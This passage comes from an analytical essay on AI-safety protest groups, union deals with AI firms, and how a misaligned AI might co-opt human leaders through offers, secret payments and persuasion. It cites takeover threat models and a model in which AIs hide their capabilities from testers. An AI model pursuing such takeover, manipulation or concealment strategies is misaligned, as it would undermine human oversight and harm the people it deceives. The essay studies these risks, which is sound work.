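In autumn 2025, Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about human extinction because he thought frightened people tend to shut down. According to Morgan, Kirchner saw this as a retreat from the group's radical message and walked out of a planning meeting in November. He later asked for access to the group's money and allegedly struck Hall after Hall refused. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner and warned the police and the AI companies when he disappeared.

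On 21 November OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reports that police had received a call about a man making threats near the company's offices, and that a police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. A senior member of OpenAI's security team said there was no indication of an active threat. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing the following April, so his intentions are unknown.

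Of these episodes, this one most resembles a hard-liner leaving a group because it had moderated. But the group had softened its slogans without conceding anything to a company. Nobody else left with Kirchner, and the quarrel over money makes it harder to tell whether moderation was the cause. Stop AI's remaining members moved the other way, talking more about jobs, surveillance and weapons, and taking advice from the environmental group Extinction Rebellion on looking after their activists.

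According to Morgan, Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but the group says it removed him. He kept protesting afterward and did not turn to violence. In September he went on a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in December he went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI. By March 2026 he was marching through San Francisco in the Stop the AI Race protest, which Futurism describes.

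### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. *You can't trust violence*, by an advocate of reducing AI risk, called the attack the first violent act in the name of AI safety that its writer knew of.

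The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, although moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. It adds that he had held no role in the group and attended no events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

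The campaigns supplied these details, and they have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the suspect. An arrest does not establish a tie to either group, and using a public forum is a much weaker connection than membership. Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI also banned the suspect, and admitted that a moderator had begun deleting his messages before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

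Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. PauseAI claims nearly the opposite, that without peaceful organisations desperate people would act alone, with no one urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, but that it would be wrong to blame the violence on the groups' mere existence.

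One suspect's case cannot show which of these views is right, and a good test would be hard to run. Suppose one in 100,000 frightened people who join no group turns violent, and joining a group halves the risk. A forum with 10,000 members would then have an average of 0.05 attackers instead of 0.1. Nobody could detect a difference that small by watching a single forum, whether it was a decrease or an increase.

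The attack does not seem to have damaged relations between moderates and the industry. Five months later, Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and PauseAI went on arguing for dialogue with the industry. Lawful protests also continued, including a July march that asked the head of every major laboratory to promise a pause if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he joined because of this specific demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. A moderate demand can therefore attract new supporters as well as lose existing ones.

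### Unions that signed agreements

Trade unions are more like the parties in the earlier cases, because they have paying members and leaders who sign agreements on their behalf. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy to train teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, had already signed an agreement in January 2024 with Replica Studios, a company that makes artificial voices. The agreement set terms for consent and pay when the company copied a member's voice for video games. Some well-known voice actors publicly complained that nobody had consulted them.

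The two agreements carry different risks for the leaders who made them. The actors' union was bargaining over a threat to its members' work and could defend the result as protection. The teachers' union took money from companies whose products its members might distrust, so its leaders are more open to the charge that the companies bought them. Yet both unions joined PauseAI in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Neither agreement kept the union out of a coalition with the industry's critics, although an endorsement takes little effort and may not have displeased the companies much.

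Departures are a poor measure of credibility costs in a union. A voice actor who resigns from SAG-AFTRA has no stricter union of comparable size to join and may lose protection at work. A teacher usually has to accept whichever union represents her school district. Dissatisfied members are therefore more likely to stay and vote against their leaders or the next contract. Total membership also rises and falls with hiring, retirement and dues, so a decline after an agreement would not show that the agreement caused it. Better evidence would come from asking members who resigned why they did, or from comparing leadership elections in teachers' branches that took up the AI training with elections in similar branches that did not.

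## What would change if the offer came from an AI

Campaigners who negotiate with an AI company are dealing with people, but a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its designers intended, might one day make offers of its own. If it controlled so much money, infrastructure or weaponry that governments could not easily shut it down, it might seek an accommodation with a trade union, a church or a small country, promising safety, money or influence if they stopped opposing it.

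Nobody has observed such a case. The writing about it consists of models, historical analogies and invented stories, which can show what follows from certain assumptions but not how likely the scenario is.

### AIs that recruit allies or bargain

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three conquests that an AI could take power without godlike technology. In one of them, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he led about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies in the final assault on the Aztec capital. Some cities had joined him because they resented Aztec rule. Others stayed loyal to the Aztecs, tried to remain neutral, or joined him and then left. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. For the AI case, Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between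 two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that have become its real rulers by the end.

A human group might accept an AI's offer because it fears another human group more than it fears the AI. The usual picture of humans against machines leaves out this motive, but the conquests Kokotajlo discusses illustrate it. Cortés's allies were using a newcomer against an old enemy, much as Yemen's Islah sided with President Salih against the Socialists. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the conquests prove nothing about AI.

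A forum post, *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, considers an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but would risk being shut down if it tried to seize physical infrastructure. It argues that such an AI would do best to build a human movement first, with members ranging from true believers to opportunists. Governments would find it harder to act against the AI as the movement grew and became respectable. The post concedes that this requires AI progress to stall for a long time at just this level and no rival AI to find a quicker route to power.

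Other writers discuss offers that people might make to AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over, in return for help against more dangerous ones built later. The weak AI would act like the moderates who inform on extremists in Bueno de Mesquita's model. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, supporters of such deals think an AI unsure of winning might cooperate if given the option. The article adds that the idea is still far outside mainstream debate.

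In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard theory of war to AIs about as powerful as humanity. War destroys resources, so both sides should prefer some peaceful division to fighting. They may fight anyway if one of them is gaining power and cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

For example, suppose humans and an AI have 100 to divide in each of two periods, and each side loses 10 if they go to war. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps everything in both. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning now but would have only a 10 percent chance later. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to humans and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the AI. In the second period, the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it would leave humans at most 20. Even if it gave them all 100 in the first period, they would end up with at most 120,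 so they fight now. Both sides would do better under an agreement that gave humans 67 and the AI 33 in each period, but humans can't trust the AI to keep it.

Goldstein restricts the argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. A much stronger AI would have almost no reason to bargain with humans.

### The two sides of an accommodation

In the political cases, everybody knew who was making the offer. An AI's offer might come from a single system, many copies of one, or an alliance of different systems. Goldstein's theory applies to all of these, but a group considering an offer would need to know whether a promise from one copy binds the others. It would also need to know whether people were secretly controlling the AI. If they were, the accommodation would be an ordinary deal between people, made through the AI.

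An AI might make its best offers to the leaders whose groups are hardest to replace, rather than to those with the most devoted activists. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models a bargain between people and an AI that depends on something they supply. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. A group does better if the AI cannot replace it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite that controls computing stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent of people. Everyone else becomes worse off than before AI much sooner, unless the AI cares about human welfare.

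Such an elite differs from the opposition leaders in Buckles's model, who can demand large concessions because their activists can hurt the ruler. The owner of a chip factory has shareholders and employees but no movement to betray, so she could settle and lose almost no credibility, while the head of a protest movement might lose everything by accepting a worse offer.

The followers could be union members, worshippers or citizens. A union member can resign, but a citizen whose government settles with an AI may have to wait for an election or protest. Followers may also be more confident of victory than their leaders are. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile and so to see no need for bargaining. Followers who think an AI cannot win have little reason to forgive a leader who makes concessions to it.

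How angry followers become also depends on whether they know what their leader received. Togo's activists knew that Gilchrist Olympio's party had received ministries. If an AI rewarded a leader privately, her followers might notice only that she had stopped criticising it.

A hostile faction could refuse to work with the AI, press governments to shut it down, or turn to violence. It might also confront the people who had settled with the AI, since they could be easier to reach than the AI itself. Stop AI's protesters have similarly confronted other people who warn about AI.

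### An offer larger than any ruler's

The ruler in Buckles's model controls benefits worth 1 in total, so he cannot offer an opposition leader more than that. An AI that made the economy far more productive might be able to offer more. Buckles did not consider this case, and the following extension is not his.

Let *X* be the largest possible offer. As before, *φ* is the strength of a leader's activist base, *z* − *c* is what she gains in each period by mobilising it, and *δ* is the weight she gives to the next period. The base strength above which she refuses every offer becomes

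φ̄ = [*X* − (*z* − *c*)(1 − *δ*)]/[*δ*(*X* + *z* − *c*)].

With *z* − *c* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.9, this threshold is 0.83 when *X* is 1 and 0.95 when *X* is 2. It reaches 1 when *X* is 3, which is what a leader with the strongest possible base would gain by mobilising for ever, 0.3/(1 − 0.9). An AI with that much to offer could therefore co-opt every leader. The leader with the strongest base would demand the full amount in the first payment because her followers would be certain to leave after it.

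| Base strength *φ* | Lowest acceptable offer | Chance of losing the base in each period | Chance of still having it after two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 90% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 100% | 0% |

A ruler could already afford the first two leaders, so the larger budget adds only leaders like the last two, whose followers are the most likely to desert them. Paying these leaders more does not help them keep their followers, because the activists in the model object to the deal whatever it is worth. A leader with a base of 0.8 who received 3 instead of 0.88 would still lose that base with probability 0.8 in each period.

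Whether it matters to the AI that activists desert a co-opted leader depends on what they do next. Buckles assumes that once the leader's support collapses, the ruler keeps everything from then on. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that deserters form a hostile faction, and probably makes co-opting leaders look safer than it is. But an AI whose power was growing quickly might need only a short period of calm, so a leader who kept her followers at home for a few months could be worth co-opting even if they all left her afterwards.

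A powerful AI might also offer less than a ruler would. If protest could barely hurt it, so that *z* − *c* fell to 0.05, it could co-opt every leader with an *X* of only 0.5.

### Paying or persuading the followers

The model treats the followers' loyalty as fixed, but an AI might try to change it. For the leader with a base of 0.8, each reduction of 0.1 in the chance that her followers desert her after a deal lowers her price by about 0.096, provided they remain just as good at resisting repression. If the AI can achieve that reduction for less than 0.096 per period, it saves money by spending on the followers.

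Rulers can also win over an opposition's followers directly, by opening clinics or releasing prisoners, but they seldom know what each activist wants. An AI that talked with people one at a time might know much more. It might also weaken the followers' wish to fight, which would leave their leader with little to bargain with. For example, an AI that had won over a union's members would not need to pay its president.

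Followers whom the AI pays and followers whom it persuades might behave alike at first. The difference should appear when the benefits stop, since people who stayed quiet for the money would have a reason to resume their opposition. Those the AI had persuaded might not, even if it had persuaded them dishonestly.

It is hard to say how well an AI could persuade people to accept its power. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* rates current AI's ability to influence beliefs at 3 out of 10, but calls this highly subjective. If an AI succeeded, it would probably leave a smaller hostile faction of the people who were hardest to persuade. Its members would have a new reason to distrust their former comrades, because they could blame manipulation for the change of mind. Jordan's hard-liners could accept losing a vote because they regarded the majority as fellow Muslims who had reached a different judgment.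 People who thought the majority had lost control of its own judgment would not have that reason to accept the result.

### Safety that depends on other people's resistance

Governments in Bueno de Mesquita's model keep their promises to moderates only while they need the moderates' help against the extremists. If the same holds for an AI, a group that settles with it may be safe only as long as others resist.

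Suppose the AI gives a group benefits worth 10 a year, but only while the resistance lasts. If the resistance has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any year, the group can expect about 20 years of benefits, worth 200. If the group's help raises that chance to 50 percent, the group can expect only two years, worth 20. Like the moderates in the model, the group has a reason to help as little as it can.

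Several groups might all want to settle while somebody else resists. Suppose ten groups face an AI that rewards settling only if at least three groups resist. If three or more resist, each group that settles gets 10 and each that resists gets 4. If fewer than three resist, every group gets 2. The groups that resist are therefore protecting the ones that abandoned them, though neither side is likely to see it that way. When four groups are resisting, any one of them would gain by settling. When exactly three are resisting, each does better to continue, because settling would cut its payoff from 4 to 2. But if all ten have settled, no single group can restore that protection by changing its mind.

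An AI might also need people for work, or for the chips and electricity they supply. In Mohseni's model, people's leverage comes from the share of the AI's output that depends on them and the share they could destroy if bargaining failed. Suppose they need 20 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent of its output without them, their cooperation is worth 30 percent, and a satisfactory bargain is possible. If it could produce 90 percent without them, their cooperation is worth only 10 percent. Unless the AI cared somewhat about people, they would then have to be able to destroy more than another 10 percent of its output. A group that settles and gives up that ability weakens everyone's position, including its own.

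Mohseni assumes that AIs depend less on people as they improve. He uses examples from biology and farming to answer the objection that very unequal partnerships can last. For example, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work, even though horses had been valuable partners for centuries.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more optimistic about an AI that is stronger than people and wants what they have. If people can move between rival AIs, one that takes too much drives them away and loses future income. If they can't move, they can still threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI gains more by taking only part of their output. Both arguments require the AI to want what people produce. Mohseni finds that competition between AIs can raise the human share only up to the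 value people add, and that value falls to zero once AIs can do everything themselves.

An AI might also keep its word because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. A group that settled would then be safe even if all resistance ended. But if the AI's goals always benefit from more resources, every farm or power station it leaves to people is a loss to it. The lesson from Bueno de Mesquita's model applies only if the AI would lose something by keeping its promise, and a group might not know whether it would.

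### Whether people could check the promises

A promise is easier to check if it is specific. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which measures how often AI agents promise things they cannot deliver, defines a commitment by who owes what to whom, on what condition, by when, and what would release the promiser from it. An AI's promise that "food will reach the town within two days of the strike's end" fits this definition well, and the town will soon know whether the AI kept it. A promise that "the town will always be safe" has no deadline, so the AI can never completely fulfil it. The definition doesn't solve the problem of motive, since an AI may be able to deliver and choose not to.

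The forum post *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* similarly argues that AIs cannot credibly promise things people can't verify in the short term. People can still trade for things they can verify quickly. A group could divide a deal worth 100 into 20 exchanges worth 5 each and stop if the AI missed one, so the group would risk only 5 at a time. This could work for money, medicine or electricity, and it would give leaders something to show their followers, which the doves in Jordan's Brotherhood lacked in 2007.

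An AI cannot deliver safety in instalments in the same way. While it still needed the group's help, it would leave the group alone whether it meant to keep its promise or was waiting to break it. After ten peaceful years, the group would therefore know very little about how the AI would treat it in the eleventh, if the AI stopped needing it then.

The group would also have trouble telling when that moment was near. In another part of Mohseni's analysis, people would stop a highly capable AI from developing further if they knew how capable it was. Under certain conditions, every such AI then hides its abilities, whether or not it cares about people. If an AI values continuing to develop at 100 and expects a 30 percent chance that testers will catch the deception, it will hide its abilities as long as the burden of hiding them is less than 70 on the same scale. Better tests would make detection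 more likely. So would inspecting the AI's internal workings, but Goldstein notes that AI systems are notoriously hard to interpret.

An outside enforcer could make a promise credible, as the European Union can for its member states, but perhaps no human institution could punish a dominant AI. Mohseni points out that if another AI enforced the promise, people would have to trust that one instead. He recommends building ways to bind an AI while people can still halt its development, because any later arrangement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

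An AI has just as much reason to doubt people's promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough research note, argues that companies should be able to make honest offers that AIs have reason to believe. This could allow some trades that would otherwise fail, removing one cause of conflict. But it would only make people more trustworthy, so a group deciding whether to settle would still need evidence about the AI.

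### Differences between an AI and a regime

Opposition activists often have years of history with the regime they oppose, including arrests, stolen elections and the deaths of friends. An AI making its first offer would have no such history with its opponents. They might never have campaigned together or thought of themselves as one movement, so a leader who settled would have fewer shared loyalties to betray. But being human could become a shared identity, in which case a deal with an AI might look worse than a deal with a human ruler. The political cases don't show which is more likely, because all their rulers were human.

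Many followers might already rely on AI for their work, medical care or company. They would then lose something every day by resisting, as would a voter whose clinic depended on a co-opted minister. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* rates how unthinkable it has become to shut AI down at 8 out of 10, much higher than AI's powers of persuasion. The author's ratings are guesses, but they fit the idea that dependence could keep people quiet even if nobody had persuaded them. With followers this dependent, leaders would lose fewer of them by settling and might lose more by refusing.

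If deals were secret, leaders who made them might lose less credibility and leaders who did not might lose more. Suppose 5 percent of a movement's leaders have secretly settled and 90 percent of those leaders begin to urge restraint, while 20 percent of the honest leaders urge restraint for their own reasons. Followers who suspected everyone who urged restraint would be wrong about four times out of five. A hostile faction could exploit this by accusing any moderate it disliked, and an innocent leader could not prove that there had been no deal. Islah faces similar accusations in Yemen, but people can at least examine the public posts it has held and the public agreements it has signed.

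Speed could matter more than any of these differences. The dispute over Jordan's Zamzam initiative took more than two years to produce a formal split, and Islah spent two decades moving in and out of government. If an AI needed human partners for only a few months, their followers might not have time to discover a deal, replace their leaders or organise a splinter group. The partners would still lose credibility, but too late to affect the outcome.

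The hostile faction might also be too weak to trouble the AI. Algeria's rebels and the Houthis could fight because the states they faced had limited money, information and soldiers. A far stronger AI could ignore a similar group, though its human neighbours could not. If the faction attacked people who had settled with the AI, they would need protection from their former allies, which perhaps only the AI could provide. Its offer would then become more valuable to them as the faction grew more violent.
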